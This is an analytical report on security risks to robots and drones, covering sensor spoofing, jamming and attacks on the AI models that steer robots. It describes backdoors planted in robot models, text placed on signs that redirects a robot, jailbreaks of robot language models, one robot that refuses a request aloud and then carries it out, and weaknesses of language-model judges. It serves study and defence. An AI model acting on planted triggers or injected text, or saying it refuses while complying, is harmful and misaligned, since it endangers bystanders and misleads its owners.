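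Recent scans of other industrial equipment suggest that a new robot scan might find machines whose owners are hard to reach. Censys' *2026 State of the Internet* (2026) counts roughly 134,000 exposed industrial control systems worldwide, about 70% of them on consumer and mobile networks. Registration records for addresses on these networks often name the telephone company instead of the organisation that runs the equipment, so a researcher may have no way to warn the owner of an exposed machine. DeMarinis and colleagues were able to contact the owners of all the robots they found, most of which were at universities. Doing the same for a fleet of lawnmowers that each have their own mobile data connection, like Hookii's, would require the manufacturer's help.

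Large counts of this kind can also be misleading. Flare's *After the Minnesota Water System Cyberattacks*, a security company's analysis of exposed Rockwell industrial controllers, found that 434 addresses in a US sample belonged to only 285 groups of neighbouring addresses, so counting addresses overstated the number of installations by about half. In a larger set of 4,131, more than a third of the addresses led to mobile modems with the controllers behind them. Published totals also included decoys that the scanning companies had themselves labelled as decoys. Flare's exact correction can't be assumed to apply to robots, but anyone who publishes a robot count should check for the same errors.

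### Interference with satellite navigation

Neither databases nor internet scans cover attacks by radio. The best records of jamming and spoofing of satellite navigation come from airlines, whose aircraft automatically log signal losses. The International Air Transport Association reported that such losses rose by 220% between 2021 and 2024. Spoofing grew even faster. A working group of OPSGROUP, an association of pilots and other flight staff, estimated in September 2024 that spoofing had affected about 300 flights a day that January and about 1,500 a day by August. Much of this interference comes from armed forces defending themselves against drones and missiles, and it affects civilian aircraft that happen to fly within range.

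These figures cannot be converted into a risk for delivery drones. An airliner at cruising height has a direct line of sight to transmitters hundreds of kilometres away, while hills and buildings shield a drone at 100 metres from most of them. But a cheap jammer in a parked van that might never affect an airliner could disrupt every drone in the street.

Civilian drones lack comparable records. The best-known case is a light show over Hong Kong's harbour in October 2018, when 46 drones fell and the organisers blamed GPS jamming. People noticed because it happened in front of an audience. An amateur whose drone drifts away and crashes usually cannot tell jamming from a faulty receiver and has little reason to report the crash.

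### How often criminals attack robots

Few malicious attacks on civilian robots have been publicly confirmed. The clearest case involved Ecovacs vacuum cleaners in several US cities in May 2024. That October, the Australian broadcaster ABC reported that intruders had steered the vacuums and shouted racist abuse through their speakers, and that one vacuum had chased its owner's dog. Ecovacs attributed the incident it investigated to credential stuffing, in which an attacker tries passwords stolen from other websites. No one was seriously hurt. In the war in Ukraine, by contrast, both armies routinely jam each other's drones.

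Security companies often fill their reports with demonstrations rather than crimes. *Hacking Embodied AI*, a threat report from Recorded Future, which sells threat intelligence, describes demonstrations at GEEKCon, a security conference in Shanghai. Robots there were hijacked by voice command and short-range radio, and the takeover spread to nearby robots that were not in use.

The security firm VulnCheck estimates that attackers use about 1.4% of flaws in software in general, according to *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026), on the technology site Clubic. If the same share applied to robots, attackers would have used three or four of the 255 flaws in the new database. Nobody has published the actual number.

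Records for individual products are too small to show whether criminals attack robots less often than other targets. Radical Notion's *enabled-robotics Vulnerabilities*, a page that gathers public data, lists seven flaws for the manufacturer Enabled Robotics since 2020, none of which is in CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws. Radical Notion's *Hugging Face LeRobot Vulnerabilities* lists one flaw in LeRobot, an open-source package for training robots. That flaw has working attack code available publicly, but it is not in CISA's catalogue either. Even if criminals attacked robots as often as everything else, with a 1.4% chance of exploitation for each flaw, there would be an 89% chance of seeing none of the eight exploited.

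CISA's catalogue also might not include a robot flaw that has no CVE number or fix, even if criminals exploit it widely. The agency lists a flaw only if it has a CVE number and a clear remedy, and if there is evidence that attackers have used it.

Few attacks on robots may be known because criminals have little interest in them, since stolen data and locked office computers are easier to turn into money. Criminals may also be attacking robots without anyone noticing. Both explanations are probably true to some extent. The Ecovacs intruders, for example, were noticed because they shouted. Criminals' interest could grow quickly as robots become more common. Attackers already target other machines that control physical processes, as the attacks on Minnesota's water systems showed.

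### What people in robotics say about security

Surveys could in principle reveal attacks that never became public, as well as who protects robots and who thinks they should. Mayoral-Vilches surveyed four robotics communities in 2019 and 2020 and reports the results in his thesis.

| Group | Number of answers | Some of the results | Who is largely missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROS community, 2019 | 52 | 73% thought they had not invested enough in protection; 26% had invested | Home users; manufacturers were only 14% of respondents |
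| PX4 drone community, 2020 | 11 | 9 would invest in security for their drone | Operators of drones with other autopilots |
| ROS-Industrial conference, December 2020 | 23 to 55, depending on the question | 93% thought their robot could be hacked | Factories that do not use ROS |
| European Robotics Forum, 2020 | Not given | 86% held manufacturers and integrators responsible for cyber-incidents | Regions outside Europe; people outside the profession |

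The samples are tiny and self-selected. People who answer a security questionnaire probably care more about security than those who ignore it, so protection in 2019 was likely weaker than the survey suggests. Even in this group, only 36% of the ROS respondents used defences designed for robots, and only 26% had carried out security assessments or audits. Most relied on firewalls and on separating the robot's network from others, which can keep out outsiders on the internet but does little against an employee inside the factory or a visitor who plugs a cable into the robot.

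An earlier survey of industrial robot users, by Quarta, Maggi and their colleagues, had similar results. According to DeMarinis and colleagues, 76% of the experts surveyed had never had a professional security assessment, and 30% had robots that were accessible from the internet. Quarta and Maggi's team also searched for such robots with public search engines and identified only 28, along with thousands of industrial routers that give remote access to equipment. The survey and search results are compatible if most of the accessible robots sit behind routers, where a search engine cannot recognise them.

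In the ROS survey, 73% of respondents said their organisations were open to investing in security, nearly three times the share that had invested. Mayoral-Vilches concludes that security spending will probably grow. This is optimistic, because respondents can favour spending in a survey without committing any money. In the PX4 survey, ten of the eleven respondents valued security at 100 dollars a year or more, but 100 dollars buys very little professional testing.

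The surveys provide little evidence about attacks. Mayoral-Vilches writes that 9% of the ROS group and 27% of the PX4 group had witnessed a cyber-attack. The 27% is three people, who were asked whether they had seen any "security issues" in PX4. A programmer who had read about a bug could truthfully have said yes. The 9% is about five people. If they saw real attacks, some incidents never became public, but five unverified answers cannot establish how many.

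In a survey at the European Robotics Forum, 86% of respondents held manufacturers and integrators responsible for cyber-incidents, and 14% held end users responsible. Some manufacturers took the opposite view. *Robot vulnerabilities, contributing publicly, getting acknowledged and raising the awareness*, a forum post announcing a scheme for reporting robot flaws, recounts conversations with robot makers at the 2018 ROS developers' conference. One maker admitted that its robots had known flaws and that it left customers to solve them. Another said its robots had no security and added, "we leave that up to the user". The post does not name the companies and was meant to show that the scheme was necessary, so these anecdotes don't show how common such views are in the industry.

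The forum's 86% also combines manufacturers with integrators, although they control different parts of a robot's security. And the question was about responsibility for incidents, not for daily work such as changing passwords and installing updates. A respondent could reasonably expect the manufacturer to pay for the damage from an incident and still think that installing patches is the operator's job.

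None of the four surveys targeted households that own robot vacuum cleaners, robot mowers or talking toys. These owners far outnumber the people who program robots with ROS, and they can do the least to protect their machines. The surveys also left out bystanders, such as people whose gardens delivery drones fly over.

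## Laboratory experiments on sensors

None of the takeovers in the case reports began with a false signal to a sensor, and the best records of such signals outside the laboratory come from airliners. Most evidence about sensor attacks on robots therefore comes from experiments in which researchers build an attack and measure what the machine does.

Encryption gives little protection against attacks on sensors. It can stop an outsider from reading or changing a message between two devices that share a secret key, but the ordinary light, sound and motion that sensors measure carry no digital signature to check. If a loud sound shakes a gyroscope, the gyroscope measures the shaking, and the flight controller receives a wrong reading even if the connection between them is encrypted.

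*A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of camera spoofing. Digital spoofing alters the images on their way to the computer, while physical spoofing puts a printed pattern, a projected light or a decoy in front of the lens. Authentication can expose digital spoofing but not physical spoofing, because in the physical case the camera sends a genuine image of a misleading scene.

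### Satellite navigation

A GNSS receiver calculates its position from the travel times of satellite signals. It multiplies each travel time by the speed of light to get the distance to that satellite, and with four satellites it can solve for its three coordinates and the error in its own clock. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so a signal that seems to arrive 10 nanoseconds late adds about 3 metres to one of the distances. Satellite signals are very faint when they reach the ground, so a nearby transmitter can overpower them.

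Civil GPS has no encryption or authentication, as Scientific American's *Better Security Measures Are Needed Before Drones Roam the U.S. Airspace* explains. In June 2012, Todd Humphreys and his students at the University of Texas at Austin exploited this to take control of an $80,000 drone at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. *Drone Hack*, by Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, describes how a false signal made the receiver report that the drone was rising, so the drone descended. It puts the transmitter half a mile away, while Scientific American puts it half a kilometre away. The university's *Todd Humphreys' Research Team Demonstrates First Successful GPS Spoofing of UAV* calls this the first unequivocal demonstration of its kind.

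A year later, the group tried to lead a 65-metre yacht off course without the crew noticing. According to UT Austin's *Spoofing a Superyacht at Sea* (2013), two students broadcast the false signals from the yacht's upper deck, about 30 miles off the coast of Italy. Humphreys said afterwards that he hadn't known "how difficult it is to detect this attack". Because the transmitter was on board, the experiment doesn't show how easily someone on another boat could send the false signals.

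GNSS is a partial exception to the rule about encryption, because its signals are messages from a known sender, who could sign them. Signatures would stop simple forgeries, but an attacker could still record signed signals and rebroadcast them after a delay, which would change the distances the receiver calculates.

### False and missing LiDAR points

A LiDAR also relies on timing. An attacker's laser can create false points by sending pulses that the sensor accepts as echoes of its own. It can also hide real objects by masking their echoes. The best current attack equipment can affect nearly all the points in a sector about 80 degrees wide.

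The effect can go beyond phantom obstacles because many robots also use LiDAR to find their own position. In scan matching, the software searches for the shift and rotation that best align the latest point cloud with the previous one or with a map. To do this, it minimises the squared distances between matching points. The software can use a long wall ahead to determine the robot's distance from the wall but not its movement along it, so it also needs surfaces that face other directions.

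On an open site, one or two objects may provide nearly all the information about the robot's movement in one direction. If an attacker hides them, the matrix that describes how well the points determine its position has an eigenvalue close to zero. The software inverts this matrix to calculate its corrections, so a small error in the points becomes a large error in position.

Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2025), in *SLAMSpoof*, used this principle to find the weak spots on a route. In simulation, erasing points from a randomly chosen roadside position caused an average error of 1.1 metres, compared with 14.1 metres from a position chosen by their method. They then attacked a moving ground vehicle outdoors from up to 50 metres away and compared three localization programs. The table gives the position errors in metres. The simulated figures are averages for the most vulnerable spots.

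| Program | False points, simulation | Erased points, simulation | False points, vehicle | Erased points, vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KISS-ICP | 16.7 | 8.8 | 4.8 | 8.4 |
| A-LOAM | 4.1 | 2.6 | 4.1 | 6.1 |
| hdl_localization | 3.0 | 3.8 | 2.8 | 4.2 |

In simulation, false points did more damage than erased points to two of the three programs, but on the vehicle, erased points did more damage to all three. Nagata and colleagues think the ranking changed because precise timing is hard outdoors, where they could insert false points in only 8 to 10 of the LiDAR's 32 layers. The simulation and the road test measured error slightly differently, so the change in ranking is better evidence than the exact error sizes.

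The paper's summary reports errors above 4.2 metres for all three programs, but this is true only of attacks that erase points. An error of 2.8 metres is still serious, since a car on a highway touches the lane line after drifting only 0.74 metres. The attack was easier because the localization software used LiDAR alone and because the researchers had limited the sensor's range to 50 metres, which removed distant landmarks that might have helped.

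The older attack usually fails in city streets and rooms, where surfaces face in many directions. In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) therefore shaped and moved the false wall so that the errors it caused all pushed the position estimate the same way and added up from scan to scan. They simulated 100 attacker positions on each of three recorded courses and counted an error of 3 metres or more as a success. The new attack succeeded in 87.2% of trials on average, compared with 22.8% for a static wall.

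They also tested real lasers indoors on a rig that carried a LiDAR and an IMU, and reported a success rate of nearly 100% against three localization programs. They calculated this rate by recording the sensor data under attack and running each program 100 times on each recording with different random seeds, not by attacking the rig hundreds of times. The result is therefore strong evidence that the programs could not cope with those recordings, but only weak evidence of how often an attacker would succeed on another day in another building. The experiment measured errors in estimated position but did not test how a robot would move if it steered by the false estimate.

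Two of the three programs already combined LiDAR with the IMU, which the 2025 paper had suggested as a possible defence. Keeping the inertial sensors separate worked better. The researchers' own defence compares the movement reported by the LiDAR software with the movement measured by the inertial sensors, which a laser cannot affect. When the two disagree, the robot stops using the LiDAR and navigates by the inertial sensors until the attack ends. In simulation, the detector had a precision of 96% (the share of alarms that were correct) and a recall of 97% (the share of attack-induced errors that it caught). The defence needs no new hardware, but inertial navigation drifts, so it can cover only a short attack.

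Some newer LiDARs vary the timing of their pulses or give them a signature so they can recognise their own echoes. Nagata and colleagues expect their attack to work less well on these sensors. Only the LiDAR's manufacturer can add this protection, but a robot maker can choose to buy a sensor that has it.

### Sound that shakes a motion sensor

The gyroscope in a drone's IMU contains a tiny mass on springs that vibrates constantly. When the drone turns, the mass also moves sideways, and the chip measures how far. A mass *m* on a spring of stiffness *k* has a natural frequency of √(*k*/*m*)/2π. Sound at that frequency adds a little energy to the mass's motion with each cycle, until the chip registers a rotation that isn't happening. The flight controller corrects for this false rotation and tips the drone over.

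Son, Shin and colleagues, in *Rocking Drones with Intentional Sound Noise on Gyroscopic Sensors* (2015), used ordinary speakers to test whether sound could disrupt a drone's gyroscope. Discover's *Sound Can Knock Drones Out of the Air* reports that 7 of the 15 types of gyroscope the team tested resonated at the frequencies played, and that a drone in a test chamber quickly dropped to the ground. The team had attached the speakers directly to the drones. The often-repeated range of about 40 metres was an estimate for an extremely loud source, and the team had not tested it by flying a drone at that distance.

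Manufacturers can defend against sound attacks fairly cheaply. Jang, Cho and colleagues (2023) note in *Paralyzing Drones via EMI Signal Injection on Sensory Communication Channels* that other sensors or even cheap plastic shielding can defeat these attacks. Flight controllers in the Pixhawk family carry several IMUs that resonate at different frequencies, so one sound is less likely to disturb them all, according to Zhang, Luo and colleagues in *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles*, a review of 121 papers from 2015 to 2025. *Un-Rocking Drones* (Jeong, Kim and colleagues, 2023) proposes recovering the true values from the disturbed readings.

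Sound can also disrupt a drone's visual tracking, even when the camera itself works properly. Many drones hold the camera in a gimbal, a motorised mount that uses its own motion sensors to keep the picture steady. *Banshee* (2026) used sound to disturb the gimbal, which shifted the picture and made the tracking software lose its target or follow the wrong object. Across bench tests and flights, the attack made the software switch targets in 79.1% of trials and disabled tracking in 95.5%. Some of these trials involved direct contact with the drone. In flight tests against an industrial drone's built-in tracker, whose software the researchers could not inspect, the attack made the tracker switch targets in 60% of trials. Noise in real surroundings made the attack harder.

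### Electromagnetic interference and missing readings

A wire can act as an antenna, so a strong radio signal can change the voltages in it. Jang and colleagues used this effect to attack the connection between a drone's IMU and its control board. They found that each board had a frequency at which interference badly distorted the data, whichever IMU they attached, so a manufacturer could not solve the problem by fitting a better IMU. They demonstrated the attack on real drones and presented it as a way to stop hostile ones.

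A check code on each reading could reveal this kind of corruption, because it occurs while the reading travels between two chips. The controller would then detect that the reading was unusable, but it would still have to fly the drone without it.

*Restrictions on EMI attacks on commercial drones* explains why such an attack was difficult to test at a distance. Radio regulations forced the researchers to work in a shielded chamber, which also blocked GPS. A Pixhawk drone could not hover without GPS. A DJI drone could, but it needed to be at least 15 metres up and drifted over too wide an area for the test. Because the obstacles were the law and laboratory space, the lack of a convincing long-range test doesn't show that such an attack is impossible.

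Robot hands have the same weakness, but the attacker must be much closer. *GhostTac* (2026) used an antenna to change the weight reading of a touch sensor in the palm of a commercial robot hand, without contact. The effect shrank steadily with distance, but at the highest power tested the attack could still stop the sensor from working at 40 centimetres. A hand that senses too little pressure might crush the object it holds, or the fingers of the person passing it the object.

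An attacker may be able to disrupt a drone by blocking sensor readings instead of falsifying them. A drone's motion sensors are usually separate chips that take measurements at a fixed rate and send them to the main processor. If a chip stops sending while the drone is turning, software that keeps using the last value will go on correcting for a turn that may have ended. The repeated value looks plausible, so a check for impossible readings would miss it. Software can catch the gap by recording the time of each reading and rejecting old ones, which takes very little computing, but deciding how to fly without the missing sensor is harder.

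### Patterns that mislead cameras

Most cameras on robots feed a neural network that recognises objects. Researchers can compute a pattern that makes the network fail by repeatedly adjusting the pattern under simulated changes in distance, angle and light. Printed on a sticker, the pattern can make the software misread a traffic sign or overlook a car. A projector can also cast the pattern briefly on a road, leaving no sticker behind.

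Many drones hold their position with a downward-facing camera that tracks how the ground moves in the picture. If an attacker projects bright shapes that follow the drone, the software registers the drone as hovering while it drifts. Zhang, Luo and colleagues consider this attack most practical indoors or at low altitude.

These attacks are easier to demonstrate on a computer than on a street. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists 29 attacks on computer vision and classes 14 as physical. It gives real-world data as the test material for only four of those 14, and standard image collections, web images or simulators for the others. Some of the others also included physical trials, but the list gives a fair idea of where most testing happens. A printed pattern stays the same while the robot's view of it changes, so an attack that works on a photograph may fail as the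 robot approaches.

### How a false reading becomes a collision

A false sensor reading causes harm only if it gets through the software that processes it. Zhang, Luo and colleagues traced how false readings move through this software in the attacks they reviewed. Their main example is a roadside laser that makes a driverless car detect a vehicle that isn't there.

The object detector first has to classify the false points as a vehicle. Sensor fusion software then combines the LiDAR data with data from other sensors, and it discards the phantom if the camera shows an empty road and the software gives the camera enough weight. A tracker then follows the object from scan to scan and drops it if it appears only briefly. The planner brakes hard only if the phantom is close to the car's path. False points are hardest to create at close range, and it remains difficult to make a modern detector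 register an object less than 5 metres away.

An attack is hard to sustain over consecutive scans. If it worked on each scan with a probability of 90%, independently of the others, it would work on ten scans in a row only 35% of the time, and a LiDAR produces ten scans in a second or less. Trackers can bridge short gaps, though, which makes it easier to keep a phantom vehicle in place despite a few missed scans but harder to hide a real vehicle that is already being tracked.

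Ordinary engineering rules in driving software can block an attack by accident. One published attack places objects around a parked car so that the victim's software predicts that the car will move. Apollo, a widely used driving program from the Chinese company Baidu, may skip prediction for objects that are barely moving, in which case it would not make this false prediction. Experiments that connect a few AI models and leave out such rules can make an attack look more dangerous than it is.

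Attackers can also take sensor fusion into account. Researchers have designed objects that both cameras and LiDARs fail to detect, and have found moments when a false GPS position outweighs the data from a car's other sensors. But of the 59 attacks on object detection or localization in the review, researchers had tested only four against a system with sensor fusion, so it is unclear whether the other 55 would work on a car that uses it.

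Later stages can enlarge an error as well as absorb it. Zhang, Luo and colleagues tested this on recorded driving data. When they delayed the LiDAR by one second, the software missed a vehicle 10 metres ahead. In another test, an error of less than a metre in the car's estimate of its own position led the software to predict that another vehicle was about to accelerate towards it. Moving a phantom vehicle farther away can also help an attacker, because it can still trigger hard braking if it seems to be heading into the car's path.

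A drone's IMU has a much shorter path to the motors. Its readings feed the fast loop that keeps the drone level, with no planner in between and little time to compare sources. A badly wrong rotation rate can make the drone fall within moments, whereas a false obstacle can make it stop or turn. Manufacturers therefore have good reason to protect the IMU first, especially as shielding and a second IMU are cheap.

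### What laboratories leave out

Many experiments put the attacker implausibly close to the target. Radio power in open space falls with the square of the distance, so extending the 40-centimetre attack on the robot hand to 4 metres would take roughly 100 times the power, if the same rule held so close to the antenna. *GhostTac* also describes a longer-range set-up, but it needs a clear line of sight to the sensor. Outside the laboratory, walls, a casing or a passing person would often block that line of sight.

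Aiming is also difficult. To attack a moving vehicle, Nagata and colleagues needed a turntable that used an infrared camera to follow the LiDAR. Their device reached 50 metres, so a vehicle passing right beside it at 15 metres per second would be in range for less than seven seconds. A drone is harder to follow because it can also move up and down and tilt.

Attacks on several sensors at once are rarer still. To fool a drone that compares GNSS with its IMU and a camera, an attacker would have to send consistent false signals to all three. Zhang, Luo and colleagues list a combined attack on GNSS and IMU as a possibility that researchers have barely explored. How much protection extra sensors give will be uncertain until somebody tries such an attack on a complete robot.

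Few of these papers estimate what an attack would cost per robot. The Daily Texan's *UT research team developed software to hack into GPS-enabled devices* (2012) reports that the GPS transmitter's hardware cost about $2,000 of a roughly $100,000 budget, most of which went on the drone and a pilot. The equipment is therefore affordable, but expertise and presence on site cost more. The LiDAR attacks require someone who knows the victim's route and sensor, studies the route for weak spots and installs a device beside it. That person might then disturb every robot that passes, but would have to start again at another site. An attack through a cloud service, like Azdoufal's, is not tied to one site.

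GNSS spoofing can affect more machines at once than the other sensor attacks, because one transmitter can reach every receiver within range. A company flying a fleet over one city therefore has more reason to prepare for false GNSS positions than for a laser aimed at a single machine.

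## Laboratory experiments on control software and AI models

An AI model can misdirect a robot even when every sensor works. For example, the camera may capture a printed sign accurately, but the model may treat the words on it as a command.

### How AI models turn words into movement

AI-steered robots commonly follow one of two designs. In one, a language model writes a plan and ordinary software carries it out. In *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers*, DeGeurin (2026) describes how a spoken request to cut an apple becomes a six-step plan.

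In the other design, a vision-language-action model turns a camera image and a written instruction directly into movement. *BadVLA* (2025) describes the output for a robot arm as seven numbers: three for moving the gripper, three for turning it, and one for opening or closing it. According to *AttackVLA* (2025), the open-source model OpenVLA divides the range of each number into 256 steps and predicts a step much as a chatbot predicts the next word.

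In both designs, the owner's request and the robot's observations enter the same model. The request should set the goal and the observations should describe the scene, but the model learned to use both from examples, and no fixed rule keeps them apart. Anything the model reads, including words in a photograph, can therefore act as an instruction. A conventional flight controller receives setpoints through a separate input, so words in a photograph can't act as setpoints.

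### Hidden triggers planted in training

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone plants in a model. The model works normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a particular object or word.

*BadVLA* assumes an attacker who trains the model, for instance as a contractor. The attacker first trains the part that processes images, so that ordinary images produce the same internal signals as before but images containing a trigger produce very different ones. The attacker then freezes that part and trains the rest of the model on ordinary examples only. The rest learns to perform the task well but is never trained on the signals the trigger produces, so the robot moves erratically when they appear.

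In *MuTRAP*, Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues (2025) at Binghamton University attacked the models that robots use for planning. Many robots send their requests to a large language model on a server, and a small set of trained numbers, called a soft prompt, adapts that model to the robot's job. The researchers poisoned only the soft prompt, which shows that a robot can have a backdoor even if no one has tampered with its language model.

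| Attack | Where tested | With the trigger | Without the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| *BadVLA* on OpenVLA | LIBERO simulator, four sets of tasks, three triggers | Robot completed 0 to 5% of tasks | 93 to 100% of tasks; between 5 points worse and 3.3 better than the clean model |
| *BadVLA* on SpatialVLA | SimplerEnv simulator, three tasks | 0% | 70%; one task fell from 80%, two did not change |
| *MuTRAP* | Seven language models, two triggers each; VirtualHome simulator for normal tasks | 97.3 to 100% of plans contained the harmful steps | 99.4 to 100% of plans harmless; average task success rose slightly in all five models tested |

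*BadVLA* reports average attack success of 96.1 to 98.3%, depending on the trigger. Any failure to finish the task counts as a successful attack, whether the robot wanders off harmlessly or hits somebody. The OpenVLA results are all multiples of one-sixtieth, which suggests about 60 trials per condition. If so, the largest loss in normal performance amounts to three trials. Two cruder poisoning methods, tested for comparison, left the model unable to do anything even without the trigger, which a buyer would notice at once.

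The *MuTRAP* averages hide large changes in individual tasks. After the attack, one model's success at working on a computer fell from 96.9% to 61.5%, while its success at watching television rose from 4.7% to 50.8%. An owner who could compare these results with task-by-task tests of a clean version might have become suspicious.

The *MuTRAP* success rate also measures only what the model wrote. To show that a robot could carry out such a plan, Al Nahian and colleagues asked a real arm to serve an apple and added a nonsense trigger word to the request. The first five steps were what a user would expect, but in the sixth the arm cut a toy hand with a toy knife. This was a staged demonstration, so it doesn't provide a success rate. An attacker would also have to get the trigger word into a request to the robot.

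Other backdoors make the robot perform a specific action. *TMT* (2026) illustrates three of them in a simulator, where the robot was supposed to put soup and tomato sauce in a basket. *BadVLA* made it move away from the food. DropVLA made it open its gripper at the wrong moment. GoBA (2025), which uses everyday objects as triggers, made it pick up and carry a "toxic box" with movements that looked competent. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) warns that a few mislabelled examples in a huge training set could be enough to plant such a backdoor.

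Inspecting the training data would not catch every backdoor. *FlipVLA* (2026) plants one by changing selected bits in a finished model. A manufacturer could sign the model file and have the robot check the signature at start-up, without adding latency to the control loop. This would reveal a change to the stored file, but not a change in memory after the check or a backdoor already present when the manufacturer signed the file. The *BadVLA* backdoor survived further training, so an integrator who adapts a downloaded model to a new job may pass a backdoor on to the operator.

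### Checking the plan before the robot acts

The Binghamton group also built a defence, *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026), which it presented alongside *MuTRAP* at the robotics conference IROS in 2026. *PROTEA* uses a second language model to judge each plan. The group took 750 household plans and inserted harmful behaviour into them, such as pouring detergent into a glass and then emptying the glass into a coffee maker. Six models each judged every plan once.

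When the judge models received a whole plan at once, at least 90% of their alarms were correct. But the share of harmful plans they detected ranged from 51% for Phi-4 to 96% for Grok-3-mini. Plans to throw away something important, such as keys or a phone, were the hardest to detect.

A more elaborate version checks one step at a time and tracks what has happened to each object. It helped the three weakest judges considerably. The other three caught about as many harmful plans as before but raised more false alarms, and for Grok-3-mini the share of alarms that were correct fell from 93% to 69%. Some judges raised alarms when the robot walked towards a bin or threw away clean towels, which is wasteful but not dangerous. This version also calls a language model twice per step, so a harmless ten-step plan takes about 20 calls instead of one.

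False alarms would be a bigger problem in a real home, where nearly every plan is harmless. Suppose a judge catches 95% of harmful plans and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. If one plan in a thousand is harmful, about 98% of the alarms will be false, and the owner will probably turn the judge off.

Altaweel and colleagues created their harmful plans by inserting steps, not by running the *MuTRAP* attack, so they did not test the defence directly against that attack. A plan to cut somebody's hand should still be fairly easy to catch, but plans in which each step looks innocent are harder.

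### Signs and speech

An attacker who cannot alter the AI model's training can still attack a robot by putting words where it will see or hear them. *SoK: Security and Privacy of Foundation-Model-Powered Robots* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reviews 96 papers on robots that use large, general-purpose AI models. In one attack, CHAI, misleading signs hijack the robot's decisions. In another, PI3D, the attacker places objects with text on them so that the words still work as the camera moves. Unlike the camera patterns in the previous section, these attacks can work even when the camera and the recognition software function correctly, and a bystander could read the same words.

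BadRobot showed that voice alone can also make robots behave unsafely. It found that a robot may refuse a request aloud but carry it out anyway, so a test that records only the spoken answer would count that robot as safe. RoboPAIR bypassed the safety training of language models on robots including the Unitree Go2, and Gong and colleagues credit it with the first such attack on a commercial robot.

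Gong and colleagues rate the effectiveness of CHAI as high and that of PI3D as medium. They warn that the ratings are not directly comparable, because each paper used its own robots, tasks and definition of success. Both attacks depend on where the text is and whether the robot sees it from a suitable angle.

A partial remedy is to accept orders only from people who have proved their identity and to treat all other words as descriptions of the scene. This rule is easy to specify but hard to enforce inside a model that processes orders and descriptions together. A hospital robot also has to obey some signs, such as one that closes a corridor, so ignoring all text would make it less useful.

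### A settings page without a login

An attacker can sometimes replace a robot's instructions without talking to it. In *Network-Exposed Configuration Attacks on LLM-Controlled Social Robots*, Akingbola, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested the Reachy Mini Lite, a small social robot from Pollen Robotics. Its standing instructions, which set its personality, were on a settings page with no login. When the page was switched on, any device on the same Wi-Fi network could usually reach it.

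The researchers changed the instructions once from the robot's own host computer and once from another device. Both attempts worked, and the robot answered in French and then in Spanish. The change took less than two seconds and survived a restart. The researchers did not test whether an attacker could spy through the camera or microphone, although the paper discusses this as a possible harm.

By contrast, the paper counts all eleven attempts to manipulate the robot through conversation as failures. This slightly overstates the robot's resistance, because in one attempt it accepted a false claim that the speaker was an administrator and saved it to memory, although nothing harmful followed. Eleven handwritten prompts are also weak evidence of how the model would handle a determined attacker. The important result is that the model's resistance to manipulation made no difference once somebody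 else could write its instructions.

The robot's memory had a similar weakness. The model had a written rule against saving sensitive information, but the storage software did not enforce it. When the researchers bypassed the model, the software saved all four items they tried, including a Wi-Fi password and part of a payment card number.

To see whether other developers made the same mistake, Akingbola and colleagues searched public code built with similar tools. They found 12 genuine robot or AI-agent applications and could read the code of 11. Ten of these let anyone who could reach them change settings or trigger actions without a login. Hobbyists and students wrote the applications, so the result doesn't show how many commercial robots have the flaw.

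The flaw can be fixed with ordinary web security, by requiring a login and making the page available only on the host computer unless the owner chooses otherwise. Akingbola and colleagues expect the login to add negligible latency. The manufacturer should make these changes, since most owners will never know the page exists.

### Which parts researchers have studied

Gong and colleagues sort papers by where the risk or defence enters the robot. The following counts cover the security entries in their tables and exclude privacy studies.

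| Part of the system | Risks | Defences |
|---|---|---|
| AI model | 25 | 7 |
| Rest of the robot, including sensors and onboard network | 9 | 11 |
| Cloud services, suppliers and other robots | 12 | 5 |

The selection is meant to be representative, not complete, and it contains few defences that work inside the AI model. Six of these seven defences change the model before use, for example by training it on inputs altered by an attack or by blending its parameters with those of an earlier version. The seventh, SAFE-Dict, monitors the model's internal signals for signs of danger while the robot works. All seven need at least partial access to the model's internals, so an operator who rents a closed model cannot use them.

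Most of the testing was done in simulators, on standard datasets or on a few kinds of robot. Gong and colleagues name five recent studies that include real-world tests but do not give a total. They say it is unclear whether the findings would apply to other machines.

How much these defences reduce task success is mostly unknown. Gong and colleagues rate the side effects as low for four of the seven defences and medium for three, but these labels can't be converted into a number of failed tasks. They complain that few studies measure the trade-off between protection and performance. The false-alarm figures for *PROTEA* are among the more useful, because each false alarm interrupts a harmless task.

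Another weakness of using one language model to supervise another is that the same misleading text may fool both. Gong and colleagues therefore suggest using monitors that fail in different ways from the model they supervise.

### Collision filters below the AI model

A collision-avoidance filter is one such monitor. It sits between the motors and the software that chooses movements, and changes a command only when the robot gets too close to something. Researchers have developed filters with mathematical guarantees for humanoids, but *Not an Accident* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) showed that these filters can still let the robot hit things.

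A typical filter calculates a danger score, *m* − *d* − *kv*, where *m* is the minimum safe distance, *d* is the current distance to the obstacle, *v* is how fast that distance is growing, and *k* is a setting. If the score rises above zero, the filter looks for the command closest to the original that makes the score fall at a required rate, *r*.

Braking also reduces the score, so the score can fall while the robot is still moving towards the obstacle. Suppose *k* is 0.1 seconds, *r* is 0.1 metres per second, and the filter first acts when an arm is 5 centimetres from an obstacle and approaching it at 1 metre per second. If the score falls at exactly the required rate, the arm needs 7.6 centimetres to stop, so it hits the obstacle after about 0.07 seconds.

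A higher required rate makes the arm brake harder, but if the motors cannot brake that hard, no command satisfies the filter. In one simulation, raising the rate prevented a collision at first, but raising it beyond a certain value allowed the collision again. The best setting depends on the task, the obstacles and the position of every joint, so a manufacturer cannot choose one value that works everywhere. These filters also check only the next command, so they may steer the robot into a position it cannot escape.

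An attacker could exploit this with an ordinary request. A hospital robot might safely make a delivery or fetch a glass of water on its own, but collide with something if it fetches the water before making the delivery. The attacker would need to know the filter's settings, the robot's task and the positions of the obstacles, but would not need to break into anything.

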